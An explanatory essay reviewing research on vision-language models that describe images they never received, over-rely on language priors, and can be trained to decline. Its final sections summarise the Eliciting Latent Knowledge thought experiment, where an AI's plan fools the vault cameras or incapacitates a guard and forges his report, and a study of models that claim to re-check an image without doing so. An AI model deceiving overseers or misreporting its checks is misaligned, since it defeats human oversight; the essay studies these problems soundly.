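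When asked for a licence plate number without being given an image, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, again with no image, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image it never received and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, where a model gets details wrong about something it did receive.

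The rate depends heavily on how the request is worded. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the interfaces for programmers, but the difference largely disappeared when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Asadi and colleagues used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. Its answers named diseases far more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. Although the message falsely indicated that an image was attached, a careful doctor who got it would still report that nothing had arrived. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports a much lower rate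 from Carnegie Mellon University, where Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases with the images left out.

### What a score without images measures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper "damning" and concluded, "AGI this stuff ain't." Asadi and colleagues write more cautiously that current tests often can't show whether models use images, and they do not claim that models never do.

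The benchmark scores and the mirage rate measure different things. On most of the benchmarks, the instructions required the model to select one answer, so it had no acceptable way to point out that the image was missing. A high score under those instructions shows that many answers can be inferred from the text of the questions, not that the model failed to notice the missing image.

The ratio also gives credit for luck. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 75% with the scans, tossing a coin would "keep" two thirds of its accuracy. For three of the other benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues published enough numbers for a rough correction, which subtracts the expected score for guessing (20% with five options, 25% with four) from both accuracies before dividing:

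| Model | Benchmark | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Kept (%) | Kept, corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
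| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for questions that are supposed to be about pictures, but in every row accuracy rises considerably when the model gets the images. The numbers also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy gained from them. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA, a test about microscopy, and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, in both cases more than it scored without them.

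The best evidence that these models do use images comes from Asadi and colleagues' proposed method for cleaning up benchmarks. They removed every question that any of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. On MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, 428 of 1,730 questions remained. With images, the models got 67% to 73% of these right, far more than guessing among four options would give. On MicroVQA, they got only 15% to 23% of the remaining questions right with images, which is about what guessing would give. The cleaning also removes easy questions, so scores were bound to fall somewhat, but these models seem to get much more information from a diagram in a textbook question than from a micrograph.

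The chest X-ray result attracted the most attention. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it outscored all the multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without X-rays, it must have learned which answers tend to be right from the wording of the questions and options. The radiologists presumably had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result is therefore good evidence that ReXVQA is a flawed test of reading X-rays, and that a high score on it doesn't prove a model reads them. But it shows little about whether the multimodal models used the X-rays they received.

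In another test, GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image had been removed and was asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model behaves as if an image were present, it operates in a separate way that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. A simpler explanation may be that a prediction model produces text that fits its context, and in human writing, an answer that follows "take your best guess" is probably wrong more often than one from someone looking at the picture. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because it covered only one model and the added instruction also asked for reasons.

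### Newer models and different yardsticks

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, some of them newer, and replaced images instead of removing them. Each question came with its own image, with a black one, with another image of the same general kind, or with something unrelated. Their published rates count mirages as a share of all four conditions, so even a model that never hesitates can only reach 75%. As a share of the three invalid conditions, the rates are 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. (One of their tables lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead, so the exact versions are a little uncertain.)

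When Miah and colleagues asked the same models to first classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the models wrongly accepted only 15%, 16% and 24% of the invalid images. These models can often detect that something is wrong with the image, but usually don't mention it unless asked. Weaker models improved less, and BLIP-2, a small model from 2023, accepted every invalid image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. Seeing the images raised average accuracy from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM, where a limit on the length of answers may have held scores down. When the image was missing, the models declined to answer 43% of the document questions but only 3% of those in MedXpertQA-MM.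 This difference mostly reflects the format, since MedXpertQA-MM is multiple-choice and the document questions are not. Among multiple-choice questions alone, the models declined no more often where the image improved accuracy more.

Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether lucky guesses could affect the cleaning method. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image, but if five models had guessed at random, the figure would have been 70%. A correct answer without the image therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the text gives the answer away.

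Mirage rates from different papers are hard to compare. Miah and colleagues' numbers imply a rate of 98% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while Ahmed and colleagues report 28% for the same model on questions from the same ten benchmarks. Miah and colleagues used an AI judge that looked only for expressions of uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues' judge also received a caption of the image, and didn't count an answer as a mirage if it correctly described the wrong picture. The prompt also affects the rate. Instructing a smaller version of the model to answer directly doubled its rate from 45% to 90%.

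None of these rates directly measures image dependence, which is how much a model's answers change when the image changes and the question stays the same. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, and labels a response a likely mirage if both give the same answer in similar words. But if a model is asked the colour of a banana in a photograph and the banana is yellow, a model that examines the photograph will answer "yellow", and it may well give the same answer with no photograph. The agreement shows that the photograph made no difference in this case. To find out whether the model uses images, one would have to ask the same question with a photograph of a green banana.

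Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recognise likely mirages from the internal vectors of two open models while the image was present. These were right 57% to 75% of the time. A classifier that compared two responses to the same image, each after a slightly different wording of the same question, was up to 97% accurate. They hypothesise that some mirages come from what the question makes likely, while in others the model constructs something like a false image internally. They haven't tested this by changing the vectors and recording what happens to the answer.

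Ahmed and colleagues define image dependence mathematically. For a question q and two images v and v′ that could both accompany it, they compare the model's two probability distributions over answers:

G = average of KL( p(· | q, v) ‖ p(· | q, v′) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so G is zero only if the image never affects the answer. A model that reads images well but invents them when none is given can have a large G and still produce mirages all the time.

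### What it costs to ignore the picture

To explain why training would produce a model that ignores its images, Ahmed and colleagues first calculate how much such a model loses. Let V be the image, Q the question and A the whole answer. As with LLaVA, training reduces the average of −log p(A | Q, V).

Take one question with one image. Suppose the correct answers occur with frequencies p(a), while the model gives them probabilities r(a). Its average loss is

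Σ p(a) × (−log r(a)) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ r)

where H(p), the entropy, is the average of −log p(a). It measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The KL term is zero only when r equals p, so the best possible model outputs the true frequencies for each combination of question and image. Averaged over the data, its loss is H(A | Q, V).

A model that ignores the image has to use the same r for every image that comes with a given question. By the same argument, its best choice is the overall frequency of each answer to that question, and its average loss is H(A | Q). The difference between the two losses is

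H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much the image adds to what the question already tells us about the answer.

Suppose that in the training data, bananas are yellow in 90% of the photographs and green in the rest, and that each photograph leaves no doubt. With the photograph, an ideal model has a loss of zero. Without it, the best model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, and its loss is

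0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. Ignoring the image costs at most this much, and less if some of the photographs are too dark to settle the matter. If the model always answers "yellow", it is right 90% of the time. For a question with two equally likely answers, such as which hand someone is waving, ignoring the image costs 1 bit and the model is right half the time.

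Whenever I(A; V | Q) is greater than zero, the model with the lowest possible loss uses the image, because a model that can recognise green bananas has a lower loss than one that always predicts yellow. Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that the training loss "cannot identify grounding" is therefore too strong. They do show that a model can ignore the image and come close to the minimum loss when most answers can be guessed from the questions, but they acknowledge in an appendix that this doesn't mean training will find such a model.

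So the explanation depends on how training proceeds. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language model, already trained on a huge amount of text, quickly learns to predict most of the answers, leaving little error for the visual part to learn from. The vision laziness that Meta's researchers found in models that received images late would fit this. But ignoring the image adds 0.47 bits to the loss on every question about bananas, and much more on many other questions, so training steadily pushes the model to use the image. The jump from 12% to 89% on documents shows that models do learn to use images when the text reveals little about the answer.

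### Inputs that never appear in training

The calculation explains why a model might neglect an image it has, but not why it would produce a mirage, which is an answer about an image it was never shown. Ahmed and colleagues cover mirages in a second proposition, which I think would provide most of the explanation if its assumptions hold.

The standard loss covers only questions paired with the images they are about, so it doesn't measure what a model does when the image is missing, black or unrelated. Training on such pairs alone therefore neither rewards a model for declining to answer in those cases nor penalises it for inventing an answer.

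The model still has to output something, and Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it behaves as if it averaged over the images the question makes likely:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image v given the question q, and the sum runs over all images. For the banana, the sum gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9. If p̂ matches the real frequencies, the result is exactly what the best image-blind model would output. So a model that uses every photograph perfectly and a model that never uses photographs can give the same answers without one. Removing the image can't distinguish these models, so a high mirage rate is weak evidence that a model ignores the images it does receive.

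Ahmed and colleagues assume the averaging rather than derive it from the training objective. A conditional model such as LLaVA never learns which images are likely, so the formula may describe its answers without describing how it computes them. Ahmed and colleagues also use the formula to explain the invented diseases. Medical images tend to end up in collections because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a question about a scan is one that shows disease. That is plausible, but a model could have learned the same bias from medical writing.

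One of their experiments supports the broader point about missing training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images raised its accuracy on such questions from 49% to 56%, but also raised its mirage rate on invalid images from 45% to 96%. Every training example had taught the model to answer, and it did so even when the image was completely black.

### Training a model to decline

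To teach a model not to answer questions about images it hasn't been shown, Ahmed and colleagues first trained the projector to match questions with suitable images. They then showed the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. They trained it to give the correct answer when the image was correct, and otherwise to say briefly that it can't answer from this image.

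They applied the procedure to ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds, which produced 15 trained versions. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate on invalid images fell in every version. The rates ranged from 0.450 to 0.882 before training and from 0.029 to 0.181 after it. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in the training, the rate fell from 0.380 to 0.052, with almost no change in accuracy. The AI judge tends to overcount mirages. On a sample that people also labelled, the judge's labels gave a rate of 0.390 and the people's labels gave 0.246, but people also found far fewer mirages after training.

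As a side effect, the models decline some questions they could have answered. The share of valid questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four versions, with a range of 3.5% to 25%. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 0.029, but it declined 44% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest to reject. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images but only from 38% to 24% on similar wrong ones. A model can reject a black image without processing the question, but to reject the wrong patient's X-ray, it has to compare the X-ray with what the question mentions, and sometimes the X-ray doesn't show enough to tell whether they match.

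Ahmed and colleagues also varied the training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this time without the projector training. The table gives mirage rates for each kind of invalid image, and the share of valid questions the model declined:

| Training examples | Black image (%) | Similar wrong image (%) | Different wrong image (%) | Valid questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72 | 37 | 25 | 2 |
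| Correct images only | 100 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Correct and black images | 0 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91 | 72 | 69 | 0 |
| All four kinds of image | 0 | 17 | 1 | 22 |

When black images were the only invalid ones in training, the model learned to decline only when the image was black. Examples of declining unanswerable questions hardly helped either when they were paired with the right images. The model seems to learn quite specific rules about when to decline, so it is unclear how well the full procedure would handle kinds of bad input that it doesn't include, such as an upload that fails halfway.

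The paper's main theorem does little to explain this success. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no model that ignores images can be optimal once training includes an additional loss, which rewards the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability with the correct image than with incorrect ones. The proof assumes that the images add some information, but under that condition such a model isn't optimal under the ordinary loss either. Their bound also implies that the extra penalty for ignoring the image is at most the additional loss's weight times I(A; V | Q), so it adds little when the ordinary penalty is small.

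They didn't use that loss in the final procedure. When they tried it, mirages stayed near their original level, because the terms for a missing image cancel out and the model learns nothing about what to do without one. The projector training uses a different loss, which compares questions with images and doesn't involve the answers, and they state that the theorem doesn't cover it. Projector training alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.450 to 0.726. Nearly all of the reduction in mirages comes from the examples of declining. In one comparison on the same model, the mirage rate was 0.061 with those examples alone and 0.060 with the projector training as well.

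Other methods have a similar effect without retraining. Using SigLIP to block questions that don't match their images lowered the same model's mirage rate to 0.060, although it answered fewer valid questions correctly than the retrained version (38% compared with 45%). Instructing the model to decline when the image doesn't support an answer lowered it to 0.070, but the model also declined 38% of valid questions.

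### A text-only model with a missing premise

These calculations don't require V to be an image. Suppose someone asks a text-only model to summarise a letter but forgets to paste it. If the model was trained only on examples that included the letter, its loss didn't depend on what it does when the letter is missing, so we would expect it to summarise the kind of letter people usually ask about. Similarly, if most letters of complaint ask for a refund, a model asked what the writer wants can ignore the letter and answer "a refund" with little increase in its loss. In this respect, a mirage is the visual version of a problem that text-only models can also have. Developers have used a similar remedy for both. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that trained text-only models to admit when they don't know something.

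Text-only training may even encourage mirages. The language model inside most vision-language models has learned from web pages, medical reports and exam solutions without the pictures that originally went with them. In that kind of text, describing an absent picture is the correct prediction. A radiology report that begins "Frontal chest radiograph" goes on to list findings and almost never mentions that the radiograph is missing. The model may therefore have had plenty of training in describing images it was never shown. An extreme example is the small model that beat the radiologists, which Asadi and colleagues trained on answers about X-rays it never received. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those of models that had the X-rays.

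## Images that contradict what the model expects

Several groups have run tests like the one with the green banana, giving models pictures that contradict their language prior. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right only 2.1% of the time, although they made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. They scored 6.1% on logos (such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe), 9.3% on flags and 2.3% on game boards with a row or column added or removed. Across all seven kinds of picture, average accuracy was 17.1%, and 75.7% of the answers gave what is usually true instead of what the picture showed.

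Vo and colleagues tested the models on grids that had no usual answer to remember. The number of circles or tally marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models were right about that cell 22.4% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fit the pattern. A model's expectations can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from its language prior.

Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including some newer than those two, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. With reasoning switched off, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, and the best model, the open Gemma 4 31B, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. The average on altered pictures was higher than in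 Vo and colleagues' test, but this may not mean that models have improved, because some of the alterations were obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads. People scored 97.5%, but that figure is based on majority votes among 25 people, which remove most individual mistakes.

When the models miscounted in altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the errors would be spread over different numbers if the models simply couldn't count. But "four" is also the best guess for a dog if a model sees the legs poorly, so we can't tell from these errors whether the model lacks the visual information or has it and doesn't follow it.

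### Redrawing the picture from inside the model

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by reconstructing pictures from a model's internal vectors. They gave a picture to a frozen vision-language model and took the vectors at the image positions after the last layer. A small Transformer passed these vectors to an image generator, which drew a new picture. They trained both only on ordinary photographs, so that neither would learn to draw extra legs by itself.

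They then used Vo and colleagues' altered animals. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructions and found the altered number in 93.4% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. When asked about the same animals, all three models scored close to zero. The reconstructions often lost fine texture, but altered colours, sizes and weights (shown on a balance scale) also survived in at least 92% of them.

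So information about the extra leg survives through the network's layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that in most current models the image comes before the question, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The image vectors are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and the model has to extract the relevant information at the later text positions.

The reconstructions don't show that the model has extracted the number of legs, though. An image can contain five legs without the model having counted them, and in this experiment people did the counting. A model might fail to count the legs, or count them and still answer with the usual number. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0% on the altered animals but got nearly everything right on a control set of animal counting questions without the misleading expectation. This suggests that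 they can count legs, but often don't when they recognise the animal.

Studies of attention differ on whether models answer wrongly because they attend too little to the relevant part of the image. Alzahrani and colleagues found that when models give the usual number, they attend less to the parts they should count. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong. The two tests use different questions, and a model can attend to a leg without counting it.

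### Instructions to follow or ignore the picture

To measure whether a model can control its use of an image, Li and colleagues collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked each question twice, once with the instruction to consider only the image and once with the instruction to ignore it. With a for the answer in the picture and b for the usual answer, a model gets credit only if both of these hold:

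p(a | image, question, "consider only") > p(b | image, question, "consider only")

p(b | image, question, "ignore") > p(a | image, question, "ignore")

A model that always follows the image scores 0% on this measure, as does a model that never follows it. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%. The six models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, averaged 14.7%. They did best on colours (32.8%) and almost never succeeded on counts (2.8%) or weights (0.5%). They sometimes ignored the image when they should have followed it, and sometimes followed it when they should have ignored it. For example, when shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, a model still answered "red".

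Li and colleagues tried two ways of improving control. First, they fine-tuned the models on 1,136 examples about places and times, which also helped with questions about colour and size. Second, to find the layers where the decision takes place, they copied the output of attention layers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In every model, copying a limited band of middle or upper layers was enough to switch the answer.

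In these layers, they learned a direction u, a vector of length 1, that separates following the image from following prior knowledge. They then changed the original model's vector h at the last position to

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

which replaces the part of h along u with a fixed amount c and leaves the rest alone. One value of c favours the image and another favours prior knowledge, with no instruction in the prompt. A random direction lowered the combined score to 5.9%, so the effect depends on the direction they learned.

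| Condition | Follows the evidence (%) | Ignores the evidence (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, image | 45.7 | 68.9 | 14.7 |
| Learned direction, image | 54.7 | 77.6 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned models, image | 62.5 | 88.4 | 52.7 |
| Original models, written statement | 73.9 | 69.5 | 43.4 |

In the last row, a sentence stating the same fact replaces the picture. The models ignored the sentence about as well as the picture, but followed it much more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but can't reliably control how they use it.

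The results support this only in part. Even with c set to favour the image, the models preferred the usual answer in nearly half the cases, so the problem is probably more than a wrong setting of c. The written statement also makes the task much easier, because it gives the number of legs. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they attribute the differences between tasks to "the visual access to the evidence, not the downstream decision". For counts and weights in particular, the models may never turn what is in the picture into an answer that could compete with the usual one.

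### Recognising Stonehenge without recalling its history

A model can also fail to connect a picture with what it knows even when the two agree. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions such as when Stonehenge gained legal protection. In one version, the question named Stonehenge and came with an uninformative image, such as random pixels. In the other, the model was shown a picture of Stonehenge and asked about "the landmark in the image".

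Ashok and colleagues kept only questions where the model could identify the object in the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the object's name. They also removed questions it could answer without either. On the remaining questions, the models answered 84.7% correctly from the name and 42.1% from the picture. The selection somewhat favours the name, because the models had already answered every question correctly with the name present, but they had also identified the object in every picture. The gap was widest for simple sums with a handwritten digit, where accuracy was 98.7% with the digit in the text and 31.3% with it in the image.

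Ashok and colleagues then examined the layers of a LLaVA model. When the model answered correctly from the picture, the answer gained most of its probability in layers 15 to 25 of the language model. When it failed, the probability tended to rise later. Its internal vectors were also more like those it produced when given both the picture and the name in successful cases than in failed ones. A simple classifier using the vectors from layer 20 detected failures with more than 92% accuracy on the four datasets built for the study, but only 64% on a set of more general questions about images.

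One explanation is that the model recognizes the object too late. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) divides the task into identifying the object and then recalling facts about it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes evidence that language models start retrieving facts about a name in their early layers. If a model identifies Stonehenge from a picture only in its middle layers, the early layers can't retrieve facts about it. Krojer and colleagues' finding that image vectors resemble word vectors from the middle layers may fit this account. Such vectors might not trigger early retrieval as a name does. The model can avoid the problem by writing "Stonehenge" before it answers, because the name is then in the text. But this takes longer, and in a crowded picture the model may not name the object the user is asking about.

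### Dogs, kennels and useful expectations

These experiments can test Shanahan's worry that a model may produce the word "dog" in response to a kennel rather than a dog. The most direct test is to remove a familiar object from a scene. According to Vo and colleagues, Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) did this and found that models often answered that the object was still there. Alzahrani and colleagues found a similar pattern with parts of objects. When they removed a part, models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when they added one.

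The background also influences the answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. This weakened the model's expectation, but about half of the lost usual answers became other errors instead of correct counts. For flags and game boards, the researchers changed more than the background.

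In the leg-counting test, however, the misleading cue is mostly the animal in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" in the question with "animal", and the results hardly changed, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. They then answered "two" based on the kind of animal, not the legs shown. Shanahan's worry is therefore justified for some objects and many details, but this doesn't show that words never depend on the right object. The models recognised the animals and usually counted correctly when they had no strong expectation.

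People rely on expectation too. Li and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as inference from what the senses provide and what the observer already believes. Expectation is useful when a picture is unclear. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and a blurred photograph is 100 times as likely to look the way it does if the dog has five legs as if it has four. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

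(1/9,999) × 100 ≈ 0.01

The odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of four legs, so "four" is the sensible answer. If the photograph is clear and the second figure is a million, the odds become about 100 to 1 in favour of five.

A model that uses its expectations well should therefore rely on them less when the picture becomes clearer or when altered pictures become more common. If its answer stays the same in both cases, it is failing to use the picture. Vo and colleagues tripled the size of their images with little effect on accuracy. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered, accuracy on the altered ones rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%, whereas people needed no warning. Both results suggest that the models give their expectations too much weight, although the improvement after the warning shows that the expectations are not completely fixed.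 Vo and colleagues also found that examples of altered animals in the prompt didn't help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that examples can.

Training does little to make a model check something that almost never varies. If one dog in 10,000 has five legs, ignoring the legs adds at most about 0.0015 bits per question to the loss, compared with 0.47 bits for the bananas. Training on varied examples helps, but only narrowly. *Beyond Perception Errors* reports that training on artificial drawings with different numbers of legs raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the altered animals from zero to between 22% and 35%, with smaller and less consistent gains on other objects.

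### Zooming in and checking again

If the information is present but unused, a closer view might help. Vo and colleagues let o4-mini crop and enlarge their pictures with code, but its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used these tools on just 30% of the questions, and its accuracy was higher when it spent longer using them, so part of the problem may be that it used them too little.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, removed that choice by giving models crops and enlargements of the relevant part. This improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it had little effect on several open models or even made them worse. A failure after zooming is informative because the model has received a close view of the part that contradicts its answer. An improvement is harder to interpret if the model was also trained to use the tools. *Learning to Think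 with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies that found most of the gain from such training came from the model's own abilities, not from the enlarged images.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. It raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points in Alzahrani and colleagues' test of four models. In Vo and colleagues' data, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell, though models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning consistently made models follow their priors more. Directly suppressing the prior while the model generates its answer worked better, as did training on unusual but true facts.

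A model may also write that it is checking the image again without doing so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this by replacing the picture with a similar one that had a different meaning, after the model's reasoning included a phrase about checking the figure. The models often missed the change, and accuracy fell by as much as 60%. Models trained to reason at length were nearly three times as vulnerable as their ordinary counterparts. One possible reason is that the model's text already describes the first picture by this point, so the most probable continuation agrees with that description.

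## Predicting camera images and knowing what is in front of the camera

In the tests with altered pictures, an answer counted as correct if it matched the picture. But a picture can be misleading, and a model that predicts pictures perfectly predicts the misleading ones too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a thought experiment about this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of powerful AI systems.

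### A diamond in a vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The system's prediction model takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. The model would then correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, and people would approve of the video even though the real diamond is gone.

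Let c be the video so far, a the actions, c′ the later video, and w everything that happens in the vault, including to the camera. Then

p(c′ | c, a) = Σ p(c′ | w) × p(w | c, a)

where the sum runs over every possible w. The diamond's owners want to know the last factor, but training scores only the total on the left. For a single plan, a model that expects the diamond to stay and a model that expects a perfect fake can have the same loss. Even so, Christiano and colleagues think that an accurate model would in some sense "know" about the theft. It could hardly predict what the camera shows after a complicated break-in without working out what happened to the camera. The difficulty is getting that knowledge out.

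Suppose developers add a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable answers only for events they understand. The reporter could learn to translate the prediction model's internal state into an answer, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers on the training examples, and so have the same loss, unless the people who wrote the answers made a mistake. In that case the second method has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

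Better answers in the training data only partly solve this problem. A person could stage a theft and then label the video truthfully, which would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates an extremely careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would do well in training and still miss a trick that no person would think of. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their argument doesn't show that real models usually learn to imitate observers.

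Training on captions gives a vision-language model a similar target. The best predictor of captions writes what a captioner would write, so it would caption a photograph of a convincing fake diamond "a diamond". LLaVA's second training stage is further removed from what was in front of the camera, because GPT-4 wrote the answers without access to the pictures.

### More cameras, and text as a camera

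Adding a second camera, a microphone and a scale gives the vault's model four streams to predict instead of one. This rules out many crude tricks, but the model still predicts only sensor readings, and a plan that produces the right readings on all four sensors gets the top rating. A guard who inspects the vault and writes a report only adds another reading. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

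*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the vault example to language models and assumes from the start that the model is multimodal. The paper uses "camera" for any process that turns the state of the world into data. For a text-only model, that process includes people writing things down, websites publishing some of them, and developers collecting, filtering and tokenising the result. A multimodal model's cameras produce more kinds of data, so the paper treats it as a natural extension of a text-only model.

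This supports the claim that both kinds of model do the same thing, but to do it well they have to model more than data. To predict a camera's images well, a model has to represent the camera and the world around it, because almost anything in the world could later affect the image. A text-only model likewise needs to represent more than an author, since what people write depends on their surroundings. According to the paper, a model will probably represent those surroundings in more detail than distant events, because each additional part of the world it simulates improves its predictions less.

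A user can give the model only observations, such as video or text, and can get only predicted observations back. For example, the user can ask it to continue from a video that shows a diamond, but can't make it continue from the fact that a diamond is there. If a prompt starts with the words "New York Times", that is evidence only that those words appear, and a parody may start with the same words. A web address in the training data would be better evidence of the source, but someone can fake that too. The difference between what an image shows and what is there rarely matters in ordinary data, because nearly every photograph that seems to show a dog does show one. It matters when someone has a reason to make the image misleading, or when a system searches for actions that produce a good image.

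*Conditioning Predictive Models* fits Emu3 better than LLaVA, because the only "camera" whose output LLaVA predicts is the process that produced the answers.

### When sensors agree

However, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* points out that cameras at different angles show consistent views of the diamond, and that its position and appearance hardly change over time. A model could learn a separate rule for each camera, but a single diamond explains all the views. The simplest model that predicts many sensor readings may therefore be one that represents the true state of the vault.

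How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail independently. In this made-up example, each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of still registering a diamond after a theft. The middle column below assumes independent failures. The last column adds a trick that fools all the sensors at once in 1 theft out of 1,000.

| Sensors | Thefts that no sensor detects, independent failures | The same, with a trick that fools all sensors |
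|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

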